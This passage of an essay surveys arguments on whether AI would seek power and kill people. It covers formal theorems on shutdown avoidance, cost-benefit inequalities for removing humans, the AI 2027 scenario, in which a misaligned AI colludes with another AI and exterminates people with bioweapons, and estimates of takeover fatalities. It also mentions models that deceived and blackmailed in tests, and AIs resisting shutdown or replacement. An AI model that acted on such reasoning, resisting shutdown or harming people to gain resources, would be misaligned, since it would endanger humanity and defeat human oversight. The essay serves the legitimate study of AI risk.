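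How often shutdown is the best choice depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If $\gamma$ is 0, the agent cares only about its next state, and with random rewards, shutdown is the best of the three exits a third of the time. If $\gamma$ is very close to 1, that falls to about 24 per cent in the two-room example. Options are worth less to a short-sighted agent, which fits Bostrom's point that a goal must extend some way into the future before it gives an agent a reason to preserve itself.

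Turner and colleagues present their work partly as a reply to people, including LeCun and Zador, who suspect that talk of power-seeking AI is anthropomorphic. They succeed on that point because the agent in the two rooms has no psychology beyond a list of numbers. They also acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that real tasks usually hide part of the situation from the agent, and they don't claim to prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

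Their measure of power can also be misleading. An optimal policy would pick the winning lottery numbers, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. The more powerful route also isn't always the better one. In another of their examples, one route keeps three final states open and the other keeps only two, but the second route is better for two-thirds of goals because it reaches its final states sooner.

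### Counting sheep

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs but denies that they support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many kinds of agent would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make an AI harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower us, but it doesn't show that the AI would try. In the theorems, having more power only means being better placed to get what one wants, which could be something benign, such as saving the whales.

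Turner and colleagues come close to conceding this. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say that they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers others. In the inequality for clearing the town, the theorem bears on $R$, the loss the AI expects from human interference, because shutdown would be a loss for most goals. But the theorem gives no information about $w$, the weight the AI puts on each life, or about how large $R$ would be compared with what the AI would lose by removing people.

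Thorstad also thinks the threat would be too easy to fix. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can move freely within but never leave. Each state represents something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of both rooms, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the opening count, an AI with nine outcomes outside Dreamland and 991 inside would go to Dreamland for 99.1 per cent of its goals.

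If this conclusion were right, we could solve the problem just by telling AIs about Dreamland. The obvious objection is that a sophisticated agent would see one session of sheep-counting as much like another. But then the number of states no longer matters, and the fact that shutdown is a single state gives us no reason to expect agents to avoid it. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection, and it seems better than accepting the conclusion. If a robot's goal is to deliver coffee, the number of ways it could spend its time without delivering any is irrelevant to its choice. We can make one option look more popular than another by dividing it more finely, so we can't tell from the count alone how often a real AI would prefer to stay on.

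His remaining objection is to the relabelling. An agent that values shutdown at 3, both spots in the left-hand room at 2 and both on the right at 1 would let people shut it down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, we get an agent that would go right, but the original agent still acts on its own values. The relabelled values are evidence about its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with them.

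Thorstad doubts that it could. He says that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With different genes and parents he might have been a different person, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those two values swapped. If we add blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her, most ways of reassigning his values among the options favour a crime, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one.

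This is his most important objection, because the theorem leaves out training, and an AI's goals depend on how people train it. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good goals, but add that it may be hard to specify goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence could conclude that removing itself would be better than disempowering humanity even if its moral learning were far from perfect. It might well conclude that, but it would also have to care about doing what is better. Still, a count of possible goals is at best a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the training, and evidence about how trained systems behave should replace it.

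### Measuring power without counting states

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right in the idea with a more general model. His agent moves through a decision tree, where it makes some choices and chance decides the rest, until it reaches a final outcome. Any strategy gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a *lottery*. At each point in the tree, the agent has a menu of lotteries it could still bring about. He assumes that it maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the lottery with the highest average value by its own values.

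A *random agent* has a utility function drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution doesn't favour any outcome over another in advance, it doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, and it almost never produces an agent that values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals. These conditions are supposed to describe complete ignorance about what the agent wants.

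Tarsney then asks how a random agent would choose between a branch of the tree that gives it more power and a branch that gives it less. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful branch as the less powerful one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. The answer depends on how we define "more power", and Tarsney considers four definitions.

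| Definition | A position gives more power if its menu of lotteries... | Strongest kind of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | contains the whole of the other menu and something extra | Strict |
| Interiority | extends beyond the other menu in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | contains a relabelled copy of the other menu and something extra | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | extends in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of the other menu | Strict |

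Survival is an example of inclusion. If an agent stops existing, the only lottery left is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it could presumably get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. This argument doesn't count states, so it also works in Dreamland, as long as an agent that stays out can still go in later. Free information is another example, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Extra money, energy or computing power comes closer to interiority, since it might help with whatever the agent wanted to do.

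An extra option isn't always worth having, which is why permuted inclusion gives only weak convergence. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcome A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries. One swaps the probabilities of A and B, and the other gives A 1/6, B 2/3 and C 1/6. Every agent that prefers A to B goes up and every agent that prefers B to A goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either, even though going down offers an extra lottery.

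Tarsney's results also have a consequence for how much risk an agent would take. Suppose it expects a utility of $a$ with the extra power and $b$ without it, and that trying to get the power carries a probability $p$ of a bad outcome worth $d$. It should try when

$$p < \frac{a-b}{a-d}.$$

If $a$ is 0.9, $b$ is 0.6 and $d$ is 0, the agent will accept any risk below one in three. If interiority holds, $a$ is greater than $b$ for any agent that has goals, so every such agent would accept some risk to gain the extra power, though for some that risk might be tiny.

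However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority rarely apply to them. The two permuted definitions can rank some of these choices, but none of the four can rank many others. Tarsney proves that a cleverer definition can't fix this, because no ranking that covers every pair of options can be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The alternative lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers to rule the disaster out. An agent that cares about getting one particular outcome prefers the alternative, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of success instead of 11 per cent. Which option gives more power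 depends on the kind of agent, and Tarsney's three conditions don't determine which kind is more common.

He thinks that the problem matters less if the agent could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No set of options could be better, whatever the agent wants, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. Most random agents would be tempted by that. A superhuman AI with a good chance of getting such power would therefore be more predictable than an AI with many rivals, in a world where even the strongest can't hope to come close and trying is dangerous. But an agent that already expects to do well has less to gain. If it expects a value of 0.95 without seizing power, 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of failure is below 5 per cent.

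One agent's power also needn't reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who will all accept any topping anyone suggests, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. He expects one agent's power to at least partly limit another's when they want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the exact conditions to future work. An AI might also dislike seeking power. This rules out absolute convergence, but Tarsney thinks the weaker kinds may still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it dislikes seeking power rather than enjoys it.

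### Gallow's superintelligence with random desires

Gallow also starts from random desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, assigns a value to every way the world could turn out. Gallow assumes that we don't expect her to like any one world more than any other, that she is as likely to like a world more than we expect as less, and that knowing how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes the rest. In a one-off choice between any two options, she is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is building a data centre on top of a town and the other is leaving the town alone.

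This seems to contradict Tarsney, who found that a random agent is more likely to choose survival. The two papers differ in what they count as an outcome. Tarsney assumes that an agent could survive, do nothing, and get the same outcome as if it had ceased to exist. Gallow's outcomes include what Sia did, which she may also care about. If her favourite activity is calculating digits of pi, for instance, she may not want to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms. A world where she survives and does nothing then differs from a world where she is gone, so neither set of available outcomes contains the other. Tarsney's assumption suits an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips, while Gallow's suits an AI that might also care about its own conduct.

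Gallow does find some biases when there are more than two options or several stages. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over many worlds, and averages of random numbers tend to be middling. An act with one certain result has the value of a single world, which is more often very good or very bad, so that act is more likely to be the best of several options. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example, Sia has about a 38 per cent chance of choosing the least uncertain of three acts and a 29 per cent chance of choosing the most uncertain.

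The agent also tends to prefer acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take one of ten prizes, offered on different days, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize only if she likes it better than all the later ones. If her desires are random, the chance of that is one in ten. The remaining bias is her tendency to preserve her desires.

Gallow doesn't think any of this makes catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligence. An agent can be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do it. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either. It is also unclear whether the biases favor exterminating people. People might respond unpredictably to the attempt, so it could leave a great deal to chance. Sia might also have fewer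 choices to make in a world without people, because other thinking beings tend to force decisions on an agent.

An agent that prefers to leave itself more choices later may still risk its life to get them. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so with random desires and all else equal she is more likely to play, at least if she can commit to a plan.

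But Gallow's own results are not very comforting. He proves that in a one-off choice among $k$ acts, the chance that Sia picks any given one is at least $1/2^{k-1}$. For four acts that is 12.5 per cent, and one of the four might be exterminating humanity. If we describe her choice as one among 20 acts, the guaranteed minimum falls to about two in a million, so this figure also depends heavily on how we divide up the options. Catastrophe can still be worth worrying about even if it isn't the default. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough, and Gallow allows that his results may give us some reason for concern. Both think we would need to know more about what real systems are likely to want.

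### Stripping a region for parts

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that includes resources directly, whereas the results above leave out resources such as land and water. The model divides the universe into regions. The agent spends resources on actions in each region, and some actions produce more resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. People live in one of the regions, and the agent may not care what happens there.

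Some actions pay for themselves, as solar panels do when they return more energy than it took to make them. If such an action is available in the inhabited region, and its proceeds would let the agent achieve something elsewhere that it otherwise couldn't, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. Some concern for the region doesn't necessarily change this. Let $U_1$ be the best the agent can do elsewhere without those resources, $U_2$ what it can do with them, and $\Delta$ the most that anything happening in the inhabited region could matter to it. It still takes resources from the region whenever

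$$U_2 > U_1 + \Delta.$$

In the inequality for clearing the town, this is the case where the gain $G$ exceeds the weight on the inhabitants' lives, $wN$.

A toy version suggests that an agent that cares about the inhabited region in the wrong way can be nearly as bad for the people there as one that doesn't care about it. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent's goal is to make as many of them as possible 1. It can burn a bit to get energy and use energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If it doesn't care about the inhabited region and has enough 0s to change elsewhere, it burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If it does care, it turns some of them into 1s and burns nearly all the rest. In both cases, people who had arranged those bits in a pattern they liked would lose it.

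Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that the far greater supply of energy in space would not by itself make a powerful AI leave us alone. An AI could collect energy both in space and on Earth, so it would leave the Earth's resources only if taking them used up more than it gained. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day. That is 2.8 kWh, slightly more than the energy in one person's daily food, so an AI that could collect it using few resources would have a reason to do so.

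The model similarly predicts that the agent will trade with people as long as trade gets it more than taking what they have by force. The model doesn't determine whether force would get it more, which is the important question. The agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can damage it or switch it off unless the modeller adds a special rule. People who fight back would matter only by making some actions use more resources or produce less, and the theorem takes those amounts as given.

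## From seeking power to killing people: would removal be worth its cost?

Whether an AI would gain more by force than by trade depends on amounts that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model takes as given. These amounts matter most once an AI could kill or displace people and expects to succeed if it tries. Having that power doesn't give it a reason to kill anyone.

The inequality for clearing the town, $G + R > C + wN$, covers this case if $N$ is the whole human population. $G$ was the gain from the site after subtracting anything useful the inhabitants would have done, and it helps to separate the two. Let $E$ be the resources the AI gains and $T$ the trade it loses. Removing people pays, by the AI's measure, when

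$$E + R > C + T + wN,$$

where, as before, $R$ is the expected loss from interference, $C$ the cost and risk of acting, and $w$ the weight on each life.

An AI in this position could disarm people, move them elsewhere or fence them in, instead of killing them or leaving them alone. Each term should therefore compare killing with the best option that leaves people alive. If confiscating computer chips would stop people from interfering, killing them as well adds almost nothing to $R$.

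### Energy, sunlight and the next superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives several reasons why an AI with no concern for people would kill them. The first is that living things contain energy. He recalls, without having redone the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy that the same area gets from a day's sunlight. An AI could use that energy to think faster or launch space probes sooner. A head start would be valuable because the expansion of the universe keeps moving galaxies permanently out of reach.

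Even if the figure is right, the AI could burn the biosphere only once, and ten days' worth of sunlight adds little to a project that lasts for centuries. So $E$ is positive but small. That is enough for Soares's argument, because an AI that gave human lives no weight would take even a small gain.

His second reason applies even if the AI wants nothing on Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would go dark and freeze, and people would die as a side effect.

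The third reason is that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks it would probably be easier to kill people than to protect everything against whatever they might build next. One commenter replies that a superintelligence would be much better than humans at building superintelligences, so its own successors should be the greater threat.

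An AI could also prevent people from building a rival without killing them. Training a superintelligence takes chip factories, data centres and a great deal of electricity, and a dominant AI could seize all of these. Soares's third reason is therefore a better argument for disempowerment than for extinction. It supports extinction only if guarding people indefinitely would use more resources than killing them, which is possible because even a guard that uses few resources each year would use a lot over thousands of years.

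The economist Joshua Gans doubts that $R$ would be large. He argues that people have little reason to threaten a superintelligence that is so valuable to them, so it wouldn't need to kill them in self-defence unless it had stopped being economically useful.

But people can value AI in general and still want to replace a particular system. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) compares an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent with a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The replacement is worth much more to the owner, who therefore has a strong incentive to shut down or reprogram the first AI, even if it was profitable. Gans's argument therefore applies only to an AI that expects to remain the best one its owners could have.

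### The last months of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using an AI despite evidence that it is working against the company. The AI designs its successor to be loyal to it rather than to OpenBrain. The successor wins the American government's trust and secretly reaches an agreement with China's leading AI. The two countries then replace both systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which they think will serve everyone. Most people live on a luxurious basic income while robot factories spread.

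By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones governments set aside for them, along with large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 spends about three months building around people, filling grassland and polar ice with industry and solar power. Then it decides the remaining people are "too much of an impediment". It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms until a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the survivors.

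The expansion comes from goals that training gave an earlier system, Agent-4, such as doing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues suggest how such goals could form. An AI might at first gather resources because they help it be a good assistant. Working out that connection every time uses computing power, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit of gathering resources, which is now a final goal rather than an instrumental one.

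An AI that wants power for its own sake arguably has a human-like motive. The scenario isn't anthropomorphic here, because it explains how training could produce the motive and the plot would also work without it. An AI that wanted power only as a means to more research would expand in the same way and have the same reason to hide its plans and wait until it was sure to win. The decision to kill doesn't depend on hatred either. In the scenario, Agent-4 cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects, which makes $w$ close to zero.

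By 2030 in the story, people can't interfere much with Consensus-1, although the word "impediment" suggests that they do. It controls the institutions that might have organised resistance, and it easily gets permission to build in areas where people live. People are in its way mainly because they take up space. Killing them would therefore gain it the rest of the Earth's surface, a few years before it starts launching trillions of tons of planetary material into space. That has some value, but killing them is worthwhile only if it takes very few resources.

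Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that an AI could easily eliminate humans. In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that a biological weapon would be unlikely to wipe out humanity cleanly. He says that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He also imagines wearable devices that print and inject treatments against infections as they arrive.

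Kokotajlo concedes that events would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single decisive strike. But he asks who would build the defences if the most advanced AIs were all misaligned and working together. These AIs could quietly neglect the projects that threatened their plans while visibly funding others. Davidson, who also criticised the gradual disempowerment argument, replies that people could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and become suspicious if the AIs had missed some of the best. Kokotajlo doubts that enough people would agree on what the omissions meant.

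If Buterin is right, $C$ is larger, which should make an attack less likely. But if the AI attacked anyway, a long war could still kill billions of people, even if humanity won.

### Why we don't trade with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, responds to the common argument that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. She writes that ants have a lot to offer. They could clean pipes, find leaks inside walls and carry glue into small cracks. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about \$3 worth of sugar, and guesses that \$5 a day would be an attractive wage. For that price they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria.

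We don't hire ants, she argues, because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. An AI could talk to us. Even a very simple message can help both sides a lot. If we could tell ants that we wouldn't kill them if they left the house, they would live and we wouldn't have to poison them. An AI that wanted a town's land could make the same offer to the residents, so it would have a reason to move them but not necessarily to kill them.

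Grace doesn't think this settles the matter. Ants can do many things we can't, but AI systems may eventually do everything we can, so we would then be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if we could communicate with them. But she points out that AI might become very powerful well before it can do everything people can, which would leave people with niche uses for a while.

Being useful may also be a weak defence against an AI that can take what it wants. Stuart Armstrong, in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, imagines a person who uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both gain, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

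Armstrong says that if the person could make 100 videos a day and the world lasted only one day, the AI would try to take the energy even if it had one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. That looks too low. Trade on this scale saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, while the person's energy would make 50,000. If a failed attempt only ended the trade, the AI should try when its chance of success $p$ satisfies

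$$p > \frac{50}{50{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

Now suppose the AI has enough energy of its own for 50,000 videos, and loses that too if it fails. Then it should try only if $p$ is at least slightly above one half. The risk of losing what it already has deters it far more than the loss of trade does, and that risk is small for an AI that is likely to win. Armstrong similarly concludes that people who already have some protection can expect the AI to trade with them, but that trade itself adds almost no protection.

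He thinks nations are different because much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invasion damages. An AI that could do everything better without the people would lose little by driving them out.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page on their book's website. In their example, an AI that loves symmetry might not keep us, even though people are symmetrical from left to right and make a lot of wheels, because it could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical or build factories that make better wheels. They apply the same argument to plans to make an AI value truth or beauty, since present-day people are unlikely to be the most efficient source of whatever the AI counts as truth.

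They also point out that being useful doesn't mean being well treated. Chickens are kept alive because nobody has yet found a better way to make eggs, but they live in factory farms, where conditions are often terrible. Farmers have also replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with breeds that lay more eggs and grow more meat. A large $T$ could therefore prevent extinction while leaving people permanently disempowered and miserable.

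The comparison with the best possible alternative is a little unfair, because people already exist and the alternative would have to be built. A factory owner keeps an old machine until a new one would save enough to pay for itself. An AI might likewise keep human workers until it had built something better, but if that were easy to build, this would only delay the problem.

### Making peace worth more than victory

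Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could make peace more attractive to both sides. They consider AIs of "moderate power", which have some chance of defeating people but can't be sure of it. Under present law, the company that made an AI owns it and can switch it off or rewrite it at any time. A misaligned AI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to try harder to stop it, and each side does best by striking first.

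This situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other is better off attacking, although both would prefer peace to war. The payoffs in the table below are invented, and each cell lists the AI's first and humanity's second.

| | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people keep the peace, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the peace.

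Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects its owners to switch it off and has nothing else to lose. Salib and Goldstein are also sceptical about giving AIs a right not to be shut down. Such a right makes one side better off only by making the other worse off, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. A peace treaty wouldn't be credible either, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it.

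They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then trade a cancer treatment for computing time to use on its own goals. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and billions of deals over many years would be worth far more than either side could gain by destroying the other. In the table, if future trade is worth 4 to each side, peace gives each side 7, and attacking a peaceful partner still gives only 5. Fines and other penalties could also deter an AI that had property to lose.

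War remains possible in this version. A side that expects an attack still does better by fighting than by keeping the peace, so peace depends on each side believing that the other will not attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that law could help by giving both sides a shared expectation to coordinate on.

The proposal offers much less protection against an AI that is more powerful than humans. Suppose the AI is certain to win a conflict and values everything it would take at 20. Peace without trade is worth 3 to it, so trade would have to add more than 17 for it to prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that very powerful systems may need nothing from us and risk nothing by attacking. They think some superintelligent AIs might still find human work worth buying because of comparative advantage. But as Armstrong's example shows, the AI must also prefer buying to taking.

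People might have more bargaining power if AIs were divided. One commenter on Buterin's essay suggests that a misaligned AI could offer to defeat two others for humanity in return for 80 per cent of all future resources, whereas an alliance with the other two would give it only a third. Another replies that people couldn't verify or enforce the agreement, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed their help.

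Avoidance can keep the peace without a deal. People could probably kill far more jellyfish than they do, but swimmers usually keep away from them instead. Greater power makes it easier both to avoid someone and to kill them, so an AI's power alone doesn't show that it would choose to kill. But avoidance works only while there is somewhere else to go. Most of the rainforest species that have died out did so because people wanted the land, not because anyone wanted to exterminate them. Consensus-1 avoids people for only about the first three months.

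### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky responds to some optimists who think a superintelligence would ignore the Earth because the solar system is so large. He asks how much sunlight an AI would lose by leaving a gap in a shell of solar collectors around the Sun so that light could still reach us.

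From the Sun, the Earth looks like a disc with area $\pi r^2$, where $r$ is the Earth's radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance $d$ to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with area $4\pi d^2$. The Earth's share of it is therefore

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{r^2}{4d^2} \approx \frac{(6.4\times10^6)^2}{4\,(1.5\times10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5\times10^{-10},$$

with both distances in metres. This is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky compares it with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for \$77 of his \$170 billion fortune. Arnault can easily afford it, but he won't send \$77 to every stranger who asks. Similarly, an AI would have a little less energy for its own goals if it left the gap, and the size of the Sun gives it no reason to accept that loss.

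The argument assumes that the AI wants all the sunlight it can get. Yudkowsky considers whether superintelligences might be content with a few gigawatts each. He replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another, and companies would keep going until they had an AI that worked harder. His point about incentives is reasonable, and it means that the least contented AI may matter more than the typical one. But an AI that works hard at every task its owner sets might not want the whole Sun for itself.

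The same number can support a much more hopeful view. Suppose the Sun's whole output is worth $V$ to the AI, and the value of energy is proportional to the amount. If the AI has no other reason to block our light, it will leave the gap when

$$wN > 4.5\times10^{-10}\,V.$$

So the AI needs to care about humanity's survival only about one part in 2.2 billion as much as it cares about everything else it could do with the Sun. Keeping people alive without preserving the Earth could take far less energy. As Yudkowsky notes in his essay, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts. That is about 2 parts in a million billion of the Sun's output, equivalent to a small fraction of a cent from Arnault's fortune. Growing food would use many times more.

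The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this kind of reply in the discussion under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* He agreed that a takeover could well involve billions of deaths but thought this was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance", partly because even very slight concern for people might be enough to save them. Soares answered that his post was about an AI with no concern for people, and that whether an AI would have some was a separate question. Another commenter objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who says that an AI will kill everyone also needs to be right about whether it would have that slight concern.

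Soares answers that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

A little concern for people is usually easier to produce than a lot, but it still has to be the right kind of concern. Suppose training gives the AI a slight fondness for people who look happy and express approval. A very capable AI could satisfy this more easily by making something that smiles and approves than by looking after us. At the end of *AI 2027*, bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" sit in offices, excitedly approving of everything they see. The AI also keeps scans of its victims' brains for study or possible revival, so it values some things connected with people, but not the people who were alive.

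Making $w$ larger wouldn't solve this problem, because an AI more devoted to creatures that approve would make more of them. So Soares has good reason to say that slight concern isn't automatically easy to get.

"Almost as hard" seems too strong, though. Complete alignment requires developers to get all of an AI's important values right and weight them correctly, while keeping people alive might require only one roughly correct value with a tiny weight. Some values are also harder to satisfy with substitutes that take fewer resources. One commenter suggests that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, which would rule out replacing us with other creatures. It is an open question whether training would produce such a rule and whether the rule would survive in a much more capable system.

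### How many people would die?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50 per cent of people alive at the time would die on average, and there would be about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. His estimates exclude cases where the AIs gain that power by trading for it in deals that they mostly keep. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

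The largest part of his estimate comes from industrial expansion, in which AIs might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart. He thinks this would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to keep people alive. But he expects that sparing people would very likely delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. He estimates that the delay would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

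Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive. Their training might make them care about people a little. They might also expect a reward from others who care about people, such as aliens they meet later, or agents they can never contact but whose behaviour they think is linked to their own.

He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered a lot, or competing with each other and unable to agree to slow down. Or they might never get around to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance that a small motivation exists and works. After allowing for stronger concern and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 per cent chance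 that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

The takeover itself could also be deadly. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the fight for power would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. He expects weaker AIs to kill more people in the fight, because they would find it harder to win or keep control otherwise. An AI that could take over easily has less reason to start a pandemic than one that might lose. A very small $w$ would save few people during a takeover, because the AI would be weighing their lives against its chance of getting any power.

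He adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction because the AIs actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. They might have acquired strange preferences about humans because humans were so prominent in their training. Only this part of his estimate requires an AI with a final goal of doing something to people. Even here, the goal could come from an odd preference about what humans should be like, rather than from contempt or resentment.

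The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average share of deaths is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51.$$

These figures depend on his definitions. He counts it as a death if an AI changes someone into a very different person without their consent, but not if someone willingly has their brain copied into a computer. "Extinction" covers deaths within 300 years of the takeover. The people he counts as survivors may have lost the world they knew, since an AI that cared slightly about people might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

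A commenter who accepts the structure of the argument puts the chance that AIs would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, compared with Greenblatt's 85 per cent. The commenter reasons that if developers could make an AI care about people in the right way, they would probably have prevented the takeover. This is the weakest point in multiplying such estimates, because the failures that let an AI seize power may also leave it without any useful concern for us. But an AI could care slightly about people and still take over because it cared much more about something else.

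Takeover, mass death and extinction therefore need separate arguments. An AI that expects people to interfere with it has a reason to take control, but it could then disarm them and let them live. Mass death becomes likely if killing people makes the takeover easier, or if the AI's industry ruins the places where they live and the AI doesn't care enough to protect them. Extinction would also require the AI to kill the people in submarines and bunkers, or make the whole planet uninhabitable, and to care too little to keep even a few people alive in a shelter.

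## Do present AI systems have human-like motives?

Whether an AI would keep even a few people alive in a shelter depends on what its training has taught it to value. Theorists can stipulate the values of a chess robot or a paperclip machine, but not those of the chatbots and agents that companies now sell. These run on language models, which developers first train to predict the next words in a vast amount of human writing. Much of that writing is about people who are jealous, generous, ambitious or afraid of dying, and some of it is about fictional machines that turn on their makers. A language model has no evolutionary history, but it could still pick up motives that evolved in humans by learning to imitate what they wrote.

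This counts against the evolutionary argument of Pinker, LeCun and Zador. It also counts against the fear of an indifferent machine, since a model that has learned spite from novels may well have learned pity too.

### Characters learned from human writing

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay, Amodei rejects two simple views. He points out that AI models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests, contrary to the view that a trained system could never do anything dangerous unprompted because, like a Roomba vacuum cleaner, it has no source for the impulse. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably make AI seek power. Its supporters argue that developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks and power helps with most of them, so the model either comes to want power or works out in each new task that power would be useful. Amodei thinks they have mistaken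 a vague argument about incentives for a proof.

He objects especially to the assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from human text, and he thinks later training mostly selects among these instead of installing a new goal.

He still considers a disaster possible, for reasons that don't apply to Omohundro's chess robot. A model might rebel because it has read so many stories in which AIs rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else, or develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. It might also enjoy power for its own sake, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind. He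 doesn't list contempt for inefficient people. The AI that kills people for eating animals comes closest, but it could kill them for obstructing a moral goal without despising them.

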